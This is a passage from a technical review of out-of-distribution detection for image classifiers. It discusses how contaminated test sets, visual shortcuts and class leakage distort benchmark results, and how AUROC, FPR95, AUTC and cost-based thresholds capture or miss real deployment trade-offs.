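Known classes also appear in the CIFAR pairings. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a detector for CIFAR-10 that wrongly accepted 4.28% of Places365 images, its worst result on any OOD set. Among the 100 images it scored as most familiar, a good number showed horses, cars, dogs, trucks or aeroplanes, all of which are CIFAR-10 classes. Those 100 images were selected by score, not at random, so they can't be used to estimate how much of Places365 shows CIFAR-10 classes.

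### What cleaning did to the rankings

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein removed the images with known objects from their samples and retested the detectors. The table shows the FPR95 of one ViT, in per cent, on the original set (before the slash) and on the cleaned sample (after it).

| Detector | Places365 | Species |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.5 / 39.9 | 66.2 / 40.7 |
| Maximum logit | 50.1 / 28.1 | 65.5 / 35.5 |
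| Energy | 48.9 / 26.8 | 65.2 / 34.9 |
| ViM | 48.4 / 27.5 | 58.0 / 26.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.3 / 32.0 | 49.5 / 16.3 |
| KNN | 70.4 / 53.6 | 83.5 / 65.7 |

Every detector scored much higher after cleaning, but the ranking hardly changed. On Species it stayed the same for these six detectors, and on Places365 energy overtook ViM by less than a point. The gaps between detectors changed more. Mahalanobis and MSP scored almost the same on the original Places365 images but were eight points apart after cleaning. The cleaned samples are small, with at most 172 images for Species and 162 for Places365, so differences of a point or two mean little.

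The audit also reports larger changes in rank. With another ViT, ViM had the best average on the older sets, but Mahalanobis had the best on NINCO. Relative Mahalanobis, a variant that also takes into account how far an image lies from the training data as a whole, rose from sixth place to second. But NINCO has different foreign classes from the older sets as well as cleaner images, so this comparison can't show how much of the change in rank came from removing known objects.

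### How NINCO avoids known objects

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein concluded that building a test that is both clean and difficult requires someone to look at every image. A program that could filter the images automatically would already have solved the problem being tested.

They began with whole categories from existing or newly collected datasets. Of the 64 they kept, 35 came from Species, seven from a dataset of food photographs, and the rest from sources such as Flickr and a dataset of nursing-home objects. They applied the ImageNet-1K labels strictly. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because the label "orangutan" covers them, even though the class's Latin name refers only to the Bornean species. They kept northern elephant seals, since the label "sea lion" does not cover them.

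They then checked the images one by one. A thousand classes are too many to keep in mind, so the screen showed the five that a ViT ranked most likely for each image. They dropped an image if a known object was even partly visible or if they couldn't decide. They also dropped pictures that didn't show the foreign object itself, such as photographs of animal tracks. Seeing the ViT's top five classes may have made them more likely to notice objects that ViTs recognise, which could give ViTs a slight advantage on the finished set.

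The team that built NINCO chose its 64 categories for variety and difficulty. They couldn't sample at random because there is no list of everything a classifier might meet. NINCO's average therefore covers only the categories they selected, and they advise reporting results for each category separately.

### Visual shortcuts

Removing known objects from a test set can still leave differences in style between its images and the training images. NINCO and OpenImage-O contain images from outside ImageNet, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) argue in *ImageNet-OOD* that a change of source can introduce covariate shift that detectors exploit. Huang and Li's plant photographs and the patterns in Textures are clearer examples of such differences because each set covers a single narrow domain.

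Taking the foreign images from ImageNet-21K reduces the problem, because ImageNet's makers collected them the same way as those in ImageNet-1K. But the five sets of this kind in the NINCO audit had some of the worst contamination, between 20% and 53%. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tried to keep the shared source but remove the known objects. They used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning and from which ImageNet takes its labels, as follows.

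1. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes along with every broader or narrower term. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream.
2. They removed all living things, because WordNet's categories for them are inconsistent. It doesn't list "cattle" under "herbivore", for instance.
3. They removed classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as part of a known one. If a classifier only has to tell dogs from vehicles, it may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and a cat then looks like an unusual example of a known class.
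4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from ImageNet-1K's by eye, which ruled out "viola" because of "violin". A final review of the images took another six hours.

The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, including fried eggs and capacitors. Its images look like those in ImageNet-1K, but the rules select for classes that differ from ImageNet-1K's in meaning. It contains no animals, so it can't test whether a detector flags an unfamiliar butterfly or seal.

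Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used it to test whether detectors respond more to new classes or to new styles. For new styles they used ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as paintings, cartoons and other renditions. They divided each dataset into 100 groups by each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured with a separate network trained on different photographs. They then computed the AUROC of detectors on a ResNet-50 for separating each group from ordinary ImageNet-1K images.

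At equal distances, the newer detectors were better at separating out known objects in a new style than new objects in a familiar style. A user who wants to find new classes needs the opposite. The detectors also responded strongly to covariate shift even on networks with random weights, which had never learned any class.

In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged, but the photograph's rank among the ImageNet-OOD images fell by 38.4% under ViM and 39.6% under ReAct, meaning that both detectors rated it as much less familiar. This is only one photograph, but the wider tests covered nine detectors and 13 network designs. On ImageNet-OOD, the newer detectors were only slightly better than MSP at finding new classes, which suggests that part of their lead on older benchmarks came from differences in appearance.

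*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces ImageNet-X, which also keeps the source constant, by taking both its ID and OOD classes from ImageNet-1K. It uses WordNet to sort the thousand classes into 558 groups of close relatives, then divides the classes within each group between ID and OOD. This keeps the OOD classes close in meaning to the ID ones, which ImageNet-OOD is designed to avoid. But a classifier trained on all thousand classes can't be tested on ImageNet-X, because its training included the OOD classes.

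### Grading images instead of dividing them

All of these cleaning rules assume that someone can decide whether an image is OOD. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare this to the Sorites paradox, the puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed. ImageNet-1K has the class "African elephant", yet a benchmark can count a picture labelled "African bush elephant" as OOD. They propose measuring how far each image has shifted from the ID data, without deciding whether it counts as OOD.

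Their measure uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns both into lists of numbers, or features, in a shared space. Long and colleagues learn a rotation $W$ of that space which puts information about the subject in the first half of the list and information about style in the second half. They train it on captions, because it is easy to write two captions that differ only in subject or only in style, and then apply it to images. The semantic shift of a test image is its distance to the nearest ID image in the first half,

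$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{x' \in \text{ID}} \text{dist}\big(x_{\text{sem}}, x'_{\text{sem}}\big),$$

and its covariate shift is the same distance computed in the second half.

They sorted ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of each kind of shift, making 64 groups, and tested detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. The exceptions were GradNorm, which scores an image by the size of the network's gradients, and RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of the activations before scoring. The table gives the average change in AUROC points for each step up in shift.

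| Detector | Per level of semantic shift | Per level of covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | +6.6 | −2.2 |
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 |
| ASH | +5.6 | −1.7 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Long and colleagues suspect that GradNorm and RankFeat respond to low-level image features that CLIP doesn't capture, but they didn't test this.

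The negative numbers in the last column mean that an unusual style made foreign images slightly harder to flag, which seems to conflict with the ImageNet-OOD results, where it made images easier to flag. The range of styles probably explains much of the difference. ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K have similar styles, and Long and colleagues suggest that modest changes in style mainly make it harder for the network to recognise what is unfamiliar about the subject. They also generated images with stronger changes in style, such as paper cut-outs. Many detectors improved on these as the style became more extreme, which agrees with the results on ImageNet-R. At low levels of semantic shift, the detectors also did better on generated images than on real ones, so they may have been detecting signs that the images were generated.

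Grading images by semantic shift shows where a detector starts to fail, which a single average hides. But the grades come from CLIP instead of a person's judgement of each image, and CLIP can be wrong too. A detector in use also has to accept or reject each image, so its operator still has to decide how much shift to allow.

### Assigning classes by meaning

Recalcati and colleagues still separate ID from OOD images, but not by which dataset they come from. They use a ResNet-50 trained on Places365 scenes, with ImageNet as the source of outside images. A conventional dataset pairing would count an ImageNet picture of a bed as OOD. But the scene classifier would probably label it a bedroom, which most users would accept, so Recalcati and colleagues argue that "bed" belongs with the ID classes.

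They used distance in WordNet to measure how similar ImageNet classes are to Places365 classes. Depending on the cut-off, this moved 56, 90 or 140 ImageNet classes to the ID side. Labelling classes by hand moved 356. They also added images from SUN397, another scene collection. The table gives AUROC, in per cent, for four detectors. OODL trains a separate classifier on the network's internal activations to recognise ID images.

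| Detector | SVHN house numbers as OOD | ImageNet as OOD, shared classes removed | 140 ImageNet classes moved to ID | Classes assigned by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.8 | 64.4 | 62.3 | 69.6 |
| Maximum logit | 99.0 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 75.9 |
| ODIN | 97.8 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 72.4 |
| OODL | 99.8 | 71.3 | 69.5 | 67.5 |

OODL is the best of the four on the first three tests and the worst on the hand-labelled one. A second hand-labelled version, with a looser rule for which SUN397 classes count as ID, gave the same result.

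A visual shortcut could explain the reversal. In the first two tests, every ID image comes from Places365 and every OOD image comes from somewhere else, so a detector can succeed by learning what Places365 photographs look like. In the hand-labelled test, about three-quarters of the ID images come from SUN397 and ImageNet, which also supply all the OOD images, so recognising the collection no longer helps much.

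Recalcati and colleagues give two other possible reasons for the reversal. OODL's separate classifier may perform poorly when the boundary between ID and OOD becomes complicated. Some of the study's hand labels, particularly for animals, may also match the network's mistakes, which would favour detectors that rely on its confidence. They tested one network on one ID set, so the reversal may not carry over to other networks or ID sets.

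### A held-out class that stayed in the training data

Contamination can also affect the data used to build a detector. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a case in document classification, where a network sorts documents into types such as memos, forms and résumés. The test treated memos as the out-of-distribution class, but memos were in both the network's training data and the in-distribution data used to fit the detector.

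The detector's AUROC was 0.326, far below chance. By the formula above, an OOD set containing only ordinary ID examples should give about 0.5. The lower figure means the detector scored memos as more typical than the other documents. A user who didn't know about the leak would have concluded that the method was broken. After Balachandran deleted memos from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911.

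Balachandran also proposes a test for such leaks that doesn't require retraining. It compares ordinary detectors with a simple classifier given the ID and OOD labels. If that classifier separates the two groups almost perfectly while every ordinary detector stays below an AUROC of 0.65, the supposedly OOD class was probably in the training data. In trials with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings, though many of these settings shared the same networks.

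The test gave one alarm among 24 standard pairings of image datasets, for CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. Balachandran attributes it to the difficulty of the pair. The standard pairings use a separate dataset as OOD, which makes this mistake unlikely. It is more likely when researchers create their own benchmark by holding out some classes of a single dataset.

### What cleaner data can repair

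A leaked class is the easiest of these faults to repair, because deleting the class and retraining removes it completely. Test images that contain known objects take more work to remove, but careful inspection finds most of them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein published NINCO along with 2,715 checked images from the older OOD sets, so researchers can test whether a result on those sets still holds on the cleaned images.

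Visual shortcuts are harder to remove. Taking ID and OOD images from the same source reduces differences in style, but the classes left after cleaning may be unrepresentative, as in ImageNet-OOD, which lacks animals. Cleaning alone cannot settle whether borderline classes such as the African bush elephant count as OOD, because that depends on what the classifier is for.

Detectors still fail on some test images after those containing known classes are removed. On NINCO, the best combination of network and detector accepted as in-distribution 84% of doughnuts, which the network often classified as bagels, and 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often classified as sea lions. These errors are more informative than those on older benchmarks because the images contain no known object that could explain them.

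Even a clean test set can only reveal failures on the kinds of image it contains. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein therefore added simple artificial images, including plain black ones like those from a covered lens. They tested MSP and Mahalanobis with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet-1K. On NINCO, MSP wrongly accepted 64.7% of images and Mahalanobis 65.8%, averaged over the categories, but Mahalanobis also accepted all the black images, while MSP accepted none.

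## What AUROC and FPR95 leave out: threshold, rarity and cost

Even when a benchmark's test images are clean and well chosen, the operator still has to choose a threshold. AUROC averages performance over all possible thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, which may not suit the operator. Neither metric accounts for how rare out-of-distribution images are or how serious each kind of mistake is.

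Many researchers consider it a strength that AUROC does not depend on a threshold. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025), which proposes a detector for large datasets, gives the usual reason, which is that the choice of threshold cannot bias the comparison. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which applies OOD detection to arc welding, treats the threshold as critical in real use and describes the one used for FPR95 as arbitrary.

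### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Suppose detectors A and B both give ID images normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Here a higher score means an image is judged more likely to be OOD, so the detector rejects everything above the threshold. A gives OOD images scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while B gives them scores with mean 4.47 and standard deviation 3.

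For two normal distributions,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{OOD}}-\mu_{\text{ID}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{ID}}^2+\sigma_{\text{OOD}}^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This gives $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$ for A and $\Phi(4.47/\sqrt{10})$ for B, and both equal 0.92. The next table shows what happens at individual thresholds.

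| ID images rejected | Threshold | OOD images A catches | OOD images B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 76% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 83% |
| 22% | 0.77 | 89% | 89% |
| 30% | 0.52 | 93% | 91% |
| 50% | 0 | 98% | 93% |

B is much better for an operator who can reject only a few familiar images, because it scores most foreign images far above the familiar ones. But its scores for foreign images are spread widely, so about 7% of them fall below the score of the average familiar image, compared with 2% for A. To catch those, the operator would have to reject more than half of the familiar images. The two ROC curves cross where the detectors reject 22% of familiar images. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) lists crossing curves among the known situations in which the area under the curve can mislead.

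FPR95 distinguishes the two detectors, but which one scores better depends on which of the metric's two definitions a paper uses. Under the more common definition, B scores better because it accepts 17% of OOD images, while A accepts 36%. Under the definition in OpenOOD v1.5, A scores better because it rejects 36% of ID images, while B rejects 68%.

### When foreign images are rare

Suppose the classifier receives 10,000 images and 100 of them are foreign, a prevalence of 1%. At the threshold that rejects 5% of ID images, both detectors raise false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 ID images. A also catches 64 foreign images and B catches 83, so only about 11% of A's alarms and 14% of B's are correct.

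Write $\pi$ for the prevalence, $\alpha$ for the share of ID images the detector rejects and $\beta$ for the share of OOD images it accepts. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta)+(1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

When $\pi$ is small, false alarms make up most of the denominator, even if $\alpha$ is only a few per cent. Benchmarks don't show this because foreign images are so common in them. OpenOOD v1.5 pairs the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images left after tuning with 26,032 SVHN images of house numbers, so nearly three-quarters of the images are foreign. With that mix, the same two detectors at the same threshold would be right in 97% and 98% of their alarms.

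When OOD images are the positives, precision is the share of alarms that are right. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, instead define precision as the share of accepted images that are ID. In the stream of 10,000 images, that share is 99.0% without any detector, 99.6% with A and 99.8% with B. At the same threshold, A can therefore have a precision of 11% or 99.6%, depending on whether a paper counts OOD or ID images as positive.

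Some benchmarks add the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which, unlike AUROC, changes with prevalence. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, keeps AUROC as its main metric but also reports AUPR with each group in turn as the positives. These AUPR figures still reflect the proportions in the test set, not those in a clinic. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey of detectors for network data, addresses this by reporting a separate precision–recall result for each prevalence. Image benchmarks could do the same by weighting the images they already have.

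### What each mistake costs

A low precision can be acceptable if a false alarm costs a few seconds of somebody's time and a missed foreign image could lead to a wrong diagnosis. The average cost per image is

$$C = (1-\pi)\,c_r\,\alpha + \pi\,c_a\,\beta,$$

where $c_r$ is the cost of rejecting an ID image and $c_a$ is the cost of accepting an OOD image. Dividing by $(1-\pi)c_r$ leaves

$$\alpha + k\beta, \qquad k=\frac{\pi\,c_a}{(1-\pi)\,c_r}.$$

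An operator needs only $k$ to find each detector's lowest-cost threshold. At 1% prevalence, $k$ is 1 if a missed foreign image costs 99 times as much as a false rejection, and 10 if it costs 990 times as much. The table gives that threshold for both cases, with its cost in units of $(1-\pi)c_r$.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false rejection | Detector | ID images rejected | OOD images missed | Cost |
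|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times | A | 16% | 16% | 0.32 |
| 99 times | B | 4% | 18% | 0.22 |
| 990 times | A | 56% | 1.6% | 0.72 |
| 990 times | B | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |

B is the better choice in the first case and A in the second. When misses are that harmful, the best threshold for B rejects every image, because the harm from accepting the few foreign images with very low scores outweighs the benefit of using the classifier.

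In the second case, keeping the usual 5% threshold would cost 3.66 with A and 1.78 with B, both worse than switching the classifier off, which costs 1.0. B also looks better than A at that threshold, although A is the better choice once the operator sets the threshold properly. Prevalence can have the same effect as cost. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false rejection but about 9% of images are foreign, $k$ is again 10 and A has the lower cost.

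The formula above omits two costs that Franc and colleagues include. The first is the cost of correctly rejecting a foreign image, which still takes a person's time to handle. Including it adds a fixed amount to the total and lowers the effective cost of a miss to the difference between the cost of accepting a foreign image and the cost of rejecting it. The second is the cost of wrong predictions on accepted ID images.

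They acknowledge that these costs are hard to compare because they often come in different units, such as minutes of a radiologist's time and missed diseases. Instead, the operator can set a minimum share of ID images to accept and a maximum share of OOD images to let through, without knowing the prevalence. Only B qualifies if the detector must accept at least 95% of ID images and at most 20% of OOD images, while only A qualifies if those limits are 60% and 5%.

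### AUTC and the width of the gap

In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object that the usual metrics reduce OOD detection to binary classification and take little account of the threshold. A detector that scores every ID image 0.50 and every OOD image 0.51 has a perfect AUROC and FPR95, as does one whose scores are 0.1 and 0.9. But moving the threshold by 0.02 could make the first detector misclassify every ID image or every OOD image, and would make no difference to the second.

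They propose the area under the threshold curve, AUTC, to tell such detectors apart. It requires scores between 0 and 1, with OOD images towards the top:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \text{FPR}(t)\,dt + \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \text{FNR}(t)\,dt.$$

Here $\text{FPR}(t)$ is the share of ID images that score above the threshold $t$, and $\text{FNR}(t)$ is the share of OOD images that don't. Lower is better. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the first curve is just the average ID score, $\bar{s}_{\text{ID}}$, and the area under the second is one minus the average OOD score, $\bar{s}_{\text{OOD}}$. The formula therefore simplifies to

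$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1-(\bar{s}_{\text{OOD}}-\bar{s}_{\text{ID}})}{2}.$$

The detector with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 gets an AUTC of 0.495, about the same as one that can't separate the groups at all, while the one with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.1. AUTC is lower, and so better, when a detector places the two groups far apart on the scale. A wider gap leaves more room for error in setting the threshold.

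Twelve years earlier, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) had described the same quantity in *Threshold Choice Methods* under the name macro-average mean absolute error. They showed that it is the expected loss if an operator picks a threshold uniformly at random along the score scale and all ratios of costs are equally likely. They also remarked that researchers had rediscovered the mean absolute error many times. They treat it as a baseline, since an operator who knows anything about the scores or the costs can do better than a random choice.

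An operator would normally use a sample of ID images to set the threshold just above most of their scores. This also works for the detector with the narrow gap, as long as the scores don't change. AUTC is more informative about how well a threshold would work after the scores change, but it measures this only indirectly, and its value depends on how the researcher rescales the scores to between 0 and 1.

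AUTC depends on how the scores are scaled. Suppose detector A's scores run from −3 to 5 and detector B's from −4.53 to 13.47, which covers three standard deviations on either side of each mean. Rescaling each range to run from 0 to 1 gives both detectors an AUTC of about 0.38, so AUTC doesn't distinguish them any better than AUROC does. If A then gives one image a score of 21, its range triples and its AUTC worsens to 0.46, although the other images' scores and any sensible threshold stay the same. AUROC would barely change. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC depends on scaling and that it weights both kinds of error equally. Like AUROC, it therefore doesn't account for how rare out-of-distribution images are or how much harm each kind of error does.

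### Setting a threshold without knowing the threat

Operators could calculate a suitable threshold if they had a sample of the OOD images to come, but they usually have only ID images. They commonly set the threshold to accept 95% of those. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, cite results from the first OpenOOD to warn that this can let through between 60% and 96% of OOD images. The share can also change after deployment, because different OOD images may arrive while the threshold stays the same.

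When no OOD images are available for setting a threshold, the classifier's own mistakes may be a substitute. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) proposed choosing the threshold that best separates correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones. In all its tests, this threshold was stricter than the best one for the OOD images, so it erred on the side of caution. But those OOD images came from Tiny ImageNet and two scene datasets, which don't cover everything a classifier might encounter.

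In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much an operator loses by not knowing the threat in advance, where a threat is a kind of input on which the classifier may fail. They used six classifiers trained by Lee and colleagues, with two network designs for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They combined each classifier with each of four detectors (MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box), making 24 combinations. Outside-the-Box checks whether an image's activations fall within the range seen in training.

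Every combination was tested against nine threats: three datasets with new classes, three changes in appearance (brightness, pixelation and blur), and three adversarial attacks. The detector had to reject the classifier's wrong predictions and accept its correct ones, so it was supposed to accept a blurry image of a dog if the classifier still labelled it correctly.

For each threat, they split the ID images and the threat images in half. They always tested the detector on one half of each, and they chose the threshold in four different ways:

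- ID used only the other half of the ID images, including the ones the classifier got wrong.
- ID+T added the other half of the images from the threat in the test.
- ID+O added images from the eight other threats but none from the one in the test.
- ID+T+O added all nine threats.

They first chose each threshold to maximise F1, which combines the share of wrong predictions caught (recall) with the share of rejections that were right (precision). In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting threshold rejected every image. This can happen when most of the images used for tuning should be rejected. If the classifier is wrong on 80% of them, for example, rejecting everything gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 80% and an F1 of 0.89.

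Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they repeated images from the smaller group until the two groups were about equal in size, then computed F1. In the other, they maximised the g-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct predictions accepted. The g-mean is zero if everything is rejected. The balanced F1 generally gave stricter thresholds, which caught more errors but also rejected more correct predictions than the g-mean did.

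ID+T, which uses knowledge of the threat to set the threshold, had the best average rank over the 216 pairs of a combination and a threat. Setting the threshold from ID images alone did not work as well. Dang and colleagues conclude that studies which tune and test on the same kind of out-of-distribution image may overstate how well a detector handles kinds it was not tuned on.

Generic threats didn't make up for not knowing the real one. ID+O did better than ID with balanced F1 but worse with the g-mean. Dang and colleagues also found that ID tuned with the g-mean had a better g-mean than ID+O tuned with balanced F1, while their F1 scores did not differ significantly. Adding the other eight threats also made ID+T worse. Once those eight were in the tuning set, including the real threat made no difference, because its images were such a small part of the set.

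One of their examples shows how much the choice of images can matter. It uses Mahalanobis on a CIFAR-10 classifier and FGSM, an adversarial attack that makes small changes to the pixels. The AUROC is 0.848 in every row because only the threshold changes.

| Images used for tuning | Measure maximised | Wrong predictions caught | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | g-mean | 90.9% | 31.9% |
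| ID+T | g-mean | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| ID+O | g-mean | 61.3% | 15.7% |
| ID | balanced F1 | 97.1% | 45.1% |
| ID+T | balanced F1 | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| ID+O | balanced F1 | 93.7% | 35.1% |

With the g-mean, adding generic threats raised the share of wrong predictions that the detector missed from 9% to nearly 39%. The detector scored some of the added images as unusual even though the classifier labelled them correctly, so the tuning procedure raised the threshold to avoid rejecting them. Dang and colleagues picked this example partly because the strategies differed so much, so typical differences are smaller.

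The ranking of the strategies is more reliable than any estimate of how much they differ, because the statistical tests compare ranks over many cases. The study used small networks and tiny images. Its generic threats ranged from blur to deliberate attacks, and Dang and colleagues suggest that a narrower selection, close to what the operator expects, might work better, though they didn't test this.

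They also compared the customary 95% threshold with one chosen to maximise g-mean. The g-mean threshold did better on F1 and g-mean, while the customary one did better on precision and on the share of correct predictions accepted. The g-mean threshold's advantage in g-mean is to be expected, but it held on images not used for tuning, and the threshold also did better on F1, which it wasn't chosen to maximise. However, neither F1 nor g-mean includes the operator's costs.

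### Learning the threshold in use

Another option is to start with a cautious threshold and relax it as foreign images turn up. Vishwakarma and colleagues developed such a method for settings like medical diagnosis, where an expert examines every image that the detector rejects. The operator sets a limit on the share of foreign images that the detector may accept, for example 5%.

1. At the start, the detector rejects everything, so the expert labels every image.
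2. As the system begins to accept images, it still sends a small random fraction of them to the expert. If it checks one accepted image in 50, each foreign image found this way counts as 50 in the estimate, to make up for those that nobody checked.
3. After each image, the system estimates what share of foreign images each possible threshold would let through, and adds a safety margin that shrinks as more foreign images arrive.
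4. It uses the most permissive threshold for which the estimate plus the margin stays within the limit.

If the stream doesn't change, the method provably keeps to the limit with high probability once it has seen enough foreign images. In the paper's experiments, it let through at most 5% of them. For streams that do change, a proposed variant estimates the share let through from recent images only, which shortens the time the system spends over the limit but doesn't prevent it from exceeding the limit.

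The method is slow when foreign images are rare. Their bound on the time before the expert can stop looking at every image has one term that grows with $1/\pi$ and another with $1/\pi^2$. Lowering the prevalence $\pi$ from 20%, the value in their experiments on synthetic data, to 1% multiplies the first term by 20 and the second by 400. After that time, the expert's workload depends on the detector. To let through only 5% of foreign images, A has to send 36% of familiar images to the expert and B has to send 68%, although their AUROC is the same.

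*ASAT* (2025) extends the approach by updating the scoring rule along with the threshold. It assumes that the experts' labels are correct and focuses on new classes, leaving changes in appearance for later work.

### When the familiar images change

A threshold that rejects 5% of ID images will keep rejecting 5% only if the distribution of their scores stays the same. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that, at a fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate depends only on the ID scores. A new camera, a change of season or a different mix of known classes can shift those scores even if no OOD images arrive.

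In the example of A and B, the 5% threshold is 1.64. This table shows what happens to the 9,900 familiar images if their scores change but the threshold stays at 1.64.

| Change in ID scores | ID images rejected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 495 |
| Mean rises from 0 to 0.5 | 13% | about 1,250 |
| Mean rises from 0 to 1 | 26% | about 2,570 |
| Standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5 | 14% | about 1,350 |

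A rise of half a standard deviation more than doubles the false alarms. If A still catches 64 foreign images, the share of its alarms that are correct falls from 11% to about 5%.

AUROC may not reveal the problem even when measured again on the new images. If the new camera raises the scores of both familiar and foreign images by 0.5, the two groups overlap as much as before and AUROC stays at 0.92. The detector then needs only a new threshold.

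If only the familiar images change, the operator can restore the 5% rate by raising the threshold to 2.14, but the detector then misses more foreign images. A would catch 44% of them instead of 64%, and B 78% instead of 83%. B's catch rate falls less because most of its foreign images score far above both thresholds.

The number of rejected images is not enough to identify the cause of an increase. When the scores of familiar images rise by 0.5, A rejects about 13% of all images. It would reject the same share if the familiar images hadn't changed and foreign images had gone from 1% to about 14% of the total. Someone has to look at a sample of rejected images to know whether to adjust the threshold or investigate where the foreign images are coming from.

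Retraining the network can also change the scores. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection From Semantic Similarity Scores* (2020) reports that the scores of ID images shifted significantly from one training run to the next. It recommends training five networks, setting a threshold for each and rejecting an image by majority vote. A post-hoc detector avoids this problem until someone updates the classifier, after which the old threshold may no longer reject 5% of ID images.

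### The case for AUROC

Researchers who publish a detector rarely know who will use it, how rare out-of-distribution images will be or how much harm a mistake will do. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure …*, describe the same difficulty in medical screening, where clinics may need different thresholds. With AUROC, researchers can compare detectors before they know any of this. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the images, so they can also compare a detector that uses softmax probabilities with one that uses distances in activation space.

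Sometimes that comparison is all an operator needs. If one detector catches more foreign images than another at every false-alarm rate, it has the higher AUROC, and its expected cost is no higher, whatever the prevalence of foreign images and the costs of misses and false alarms. The choice is harder when the curves cross, as they do for A and B, and a results table with only AUROC doesn't show whether the curves cross.

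Hand's more fundamental objection was that AUROC is incoherent, because comparing two detectors by it amounts to assuming different likely costs for each. The harm done by a missed disease, for example, doesn't depend on which detector missed it. For any ratio of error costs, each detector has a threshold that minimises its cost. One can therefore summarise a detector by its lowest cost, averaged over the ratios that might apply. Hand showed that AUROC is equivalent to such an average, but with weights that depend on the detector's own scores.

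Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that this follows from assuming that users always find the cheapest threshold. In practice, the best threshold on validation images may not be the best one on new images. They instead imagine a user who picks a random test image and uses its score as the threshold. If all cost ratios are equally likely and the two groups are the same size, the expected loss is

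$$\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{2}+\frac{1}{4}.$$

The weights on the cost ratios are now the same for every detector, and a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss. But even a perfect detector has an expected loss of 0.25, because the imagined user often picks a bad threshold; for A and B the loss is 0.29. Using the same weights answers the objection that AUROC is incoherent, though few operators would choose a threshold the way this user does.

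Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that the right metric depends on how the user will set the threshold. In one of their examples, a naive Bayes model has an AUROC of 0.79 and a decision tree has 0.67. The table gives each model's expected loss under three ways of setting the threshold. In the table, "cost proportion" means the cost of one kind of error divided by the sum of both costs.

| How the user sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
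|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the cost proportion | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of cases flagged equals the cost proportion | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The tree is better under the first two rules, which treat the scores as probabilities. Naive Bayes is better under the third, which uses only the order of the cases, and it has the lowest loss in the table there. Choosing by AUROC gives the right model for a user who follows the third rule. OOD scores such as energy and distance are not probabilities, so rules based on order suit them better. This supports using AUROC to compare OOD detectors.

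Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept AUROC in one related situation, where staff can review only a fixed share of cases and take the most suspicious first. The threshold then depends on the other cases in the queue, so it can reasonably differ between detectors. But AUROC gives equal weight to every possible share from 0% to 100%, which they consider seldom if ever appropriate. An operator with time to review 500 of the 10,000 images would find about 62 of the 100 foreign ones with detector A and 82 with detector B.

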